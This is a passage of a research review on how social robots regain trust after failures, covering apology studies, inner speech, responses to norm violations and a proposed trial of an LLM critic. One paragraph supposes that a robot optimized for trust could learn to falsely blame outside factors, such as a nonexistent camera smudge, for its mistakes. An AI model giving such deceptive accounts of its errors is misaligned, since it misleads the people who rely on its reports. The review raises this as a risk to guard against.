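In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a one-armed TIAGo robot. During the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or didn't close its gripper fully and so failed to pick a piece up. Each person saw three responses, one per failure: the robot carried on as if nothing had happened, apologized vaguely and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing, or explained the mistake, apologized and corrected it where possible.

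Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. When the robot had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, both kinds of admission led to significantly higher trust than silence. The vague apology did about as well as the full explanation with a correction, although some people resented having to do the robot's work. (The paper reports z-values of 3.6 to 6.4 for these comparisons and no standardized effect sizes.)

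The robot's admission that it had frozen made no significant difference. Many people had taken the pause for thinking time, so they might not have noticed the failure without the apology. A social robot probably doesn't need to apologize for every small flaw its critic detects.

The experiment can't separate the effect of what the robot said from the effect of correcting the mistake, because the robot never corrected a mistake silently. It also can't show how well an apology works after rudeness. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a navigation study in which entering someone's personal space reduced trust in a robot more than stopping abruptly did, so social errors may be harder to repair.

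Even ordinary speech might help. In *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022), 227 people watched videos of a humanoid whose gaze was either normal or faulty. The fault reduced trust when the robot was silent but hardly at all when it spoke. However, the researchers tested the silent robot in a separate experiment, after finding no effect with the talking one, which weakens the comparison. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026), Kim, Cha and Jo plan to test whether joking apologies work better than plain ones after small errors and worse after serious ones.

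*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which the explanation that best restored trust blamed outside factors. A robot trained to maximize trust after its mistakes might learn to blame a smudged camera whether or not there was a smudge. A critic for apologies would need access to the robot's logs to check that the explanation is accurate.

### After repeated mistakes

Apologies seem to become less effective with repetition. *When Robots Say No* reports that in an earlier experiment with several trust violations, no repair strategy brought trust back to its original level. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarizes similar findings for apologies, explanations and promises.

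A delivery robot in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) apologizes with a promise: "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." According to earlier work that Tabatabaei and colleagues review, a promise can restore more trust than an explanation, but breaking it reduces trust more than saying nothing would have. A robot that relies on an unreliable critic should therefore avoid promising that it won't be rude again.

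Trust doesn't necessarily keep falling with each mistake. In the puzzle experiment, it didn't differ significantly between the second and third failures. According to the abstract, a mixture of failures damaged trust more than the same failure repeated, but that difference was not significant (p = .36). The mixture did make the robot seem less intelligent after the second failure, but not after the third. Only 18 people saw the same failure each time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

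*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that in construction-style tasks, a robot's apology repaired trust in its communication more than trust in its competence. People became less willing to rely on the robot after only two errors. Optimistic participants mostly forgave a single error with or without an apology, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot do better. Changed behavior may therefore matter most to pessimistic people, whose trust is harder to regain.

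Three of the coffee robot's seven returning users reacted when it got something right that it had previously got wrong, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time." These reactions are useful feedback for a self-critique loop because they confirm that a correction worked, which would be uncertain if users said nothing.

### Robots that think aloud

A robot could also let people hear its self-criticism. Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, had people lay a virtual table with the humanoid Pepper, following rules of etiquette they had not seen. For one group, Pepper spoke its "thoughts" aloud in a different tone. If someone asked it to put the knife on the wrong side, it might wonder aloud whether the person was testing it, then ask if they really wanted to break the rule. For the other group, it gave only short, formal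 replies.

Trust rose by about nine points out of 100 in both groups, so the inner speech had no detectable effect on it. Perceived animacy (how alive Pepper seemed) rose by 0.56 points on a five-point scale with inner speech and by 0.05 without it. Perceived intelligence rose by 0.28 with inner speech and fell by 0.13 without it. Inner speech accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in how these two ratings changed (η² = 0.10 and 0.09).

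These gains are uncertain. Many people in the comparison group dropped out, leaving 18 people, against 33 in the other group, and two of the six outcomes tested were significant (p = .02 and .04). The talkative Pepper also said more and was friendlier and more ironic, which might make any robot seem livelier.

The inner speech was scripted and mostly concerned the person's mistakes. A robot with a real self-critique loop could say what its critic had found, such as "I'm standing too close, so I'll move back," which would explain an otherwise puzzling movement. But a robot that voiced every criticism would soon be tiresome, and some criticisms would embarrass the person they concerned.

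### When someone else breaks a norm

Sometimes a robot has to decide whether to step in when a person behaves badly. Mott (2024), in *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, asked people about a workplace robot that responds to sexist language. They objected to responses that blamed the wrong person, harmed bystanders, disrupted the team's work or missed a chance to teach. Some thought everyone present had a duty to respond, while others thought the duty depended on one's role, so a robot might not have it.

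People generally wanted the response to match the offense. They could accept a harsher one to protect someone, or when a measured response could not work. Mott then tested, in person and online, how a robot should refuse unethical requests, which ranged from a playful prank to bullying and tampering with pay codes. Participants preferred plainer refusals to polite hints. Mott recommends "bounded proportionality," in which a robot responds more firmly to more serious violations, but within limits.

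Participants also asked how the robot had detected the violation and worried about surveillance. A robot can't object to a remark unless it was listening, and some people may prefer a robot that misses the remark. When the robot may have misheard, saying nothing or checking privately with the person affected is probably safer than a public rebuke.

### What each kind of study can show

Hidden operators ran some of the robots in these studies. *Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026) uses recordings of a shop robot, whose operator responded to customers' nonverbal behavior, to build a language-model version of it. Such recordings show how people behave around a robot guided by human judgment. An autonomous robot will misread more people and so provoke different reactions, as the café robot might without its operator. Operator studies are more realistic for therapy robots that work with children because,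 as Mott notes, people operate those robots in practice.

| Kind of study | Example | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video ratings | CRISP, Lee and colleagues | Which of several behaviors looks better to many viewers | How it feels to be the person addressed |
| Laboratory encounter | Tabatabaei and colleagues | Whether one change caused a difference | Whether people would walk away |
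| Hidden operator | *Breaking the 15% Barrier* | How people react to a capable robot | How they react to the software's own mistakes |
| Public deployment | The coffee robot | What people do when nobody is directing them | Why they did it |

People looked at their phones in 38% of interactions with the coffee robot and filmed it in 44%, which few laboratory studies would allow. But few of them answered the survey afterwards, so the researchers know much less about what people thought than about what they did.

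The three-week study was too short to show much about long-term use, since only seven people started repeat interactions. Five of them stopped filming and three paid less attention to the robot. If this is typical, a robot that learns from people's reactions will get less feedback as they get used to it, and it could easily misclassify their boredom as approval.

### The trial that is missing

No published live trial seems to have compared a robot with and without a language or vision-language model that judges the robot's social behavior from the model's own impression. The small-talk test with Jibo comes closest, but its observer relied on measurements from separate programs. The next closest is the robot arm that watched people's faces, but it corrected mistakes in the task.

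A suitable trial could use a reception robot that greets visitors, gives directions and sometimes has to interrupt a conversation. Visitors would meet one of three versions:

1. The robot acts on its first plan.
2. A critic judges the plan, and the robot revises it before acting.
3. The robot revises its plan equally often and with the same delay, but without criticism.

The third version would separate the benefit of the criticism from that of extra attempts, which the CRISP study could not do. Each visitor should meet only one version, because first impressions carried over between sessions in the joke experiment. Visitors would then rate the robot privately. Observers who didn't know which version they were watching would record whether people stepped back, cut the conversation short or avoided the robot as they left.

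For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions, each needs about this many people:

n ≈ 16 / d²

CRISP's replanning raised video ratings by about 0.6 standard deviations. An in-person trial comparing three versions would need 44 people per version, or 132 in total, to reliably detect an effect that large. If the effect were half as large in person, the trial would need about 180 people per version. The robot-arm experiment had 14 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more.

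The researchers should also save every plan the critic approved or rejected and have people judge a sample of them. If the second version did no better than the first, their judgments would show whether the critic had missed the rude plans or the robot had failed to improve them. The trial should then continue for several months with regular visitors, so that the robot makes more than one mistake with the same person.
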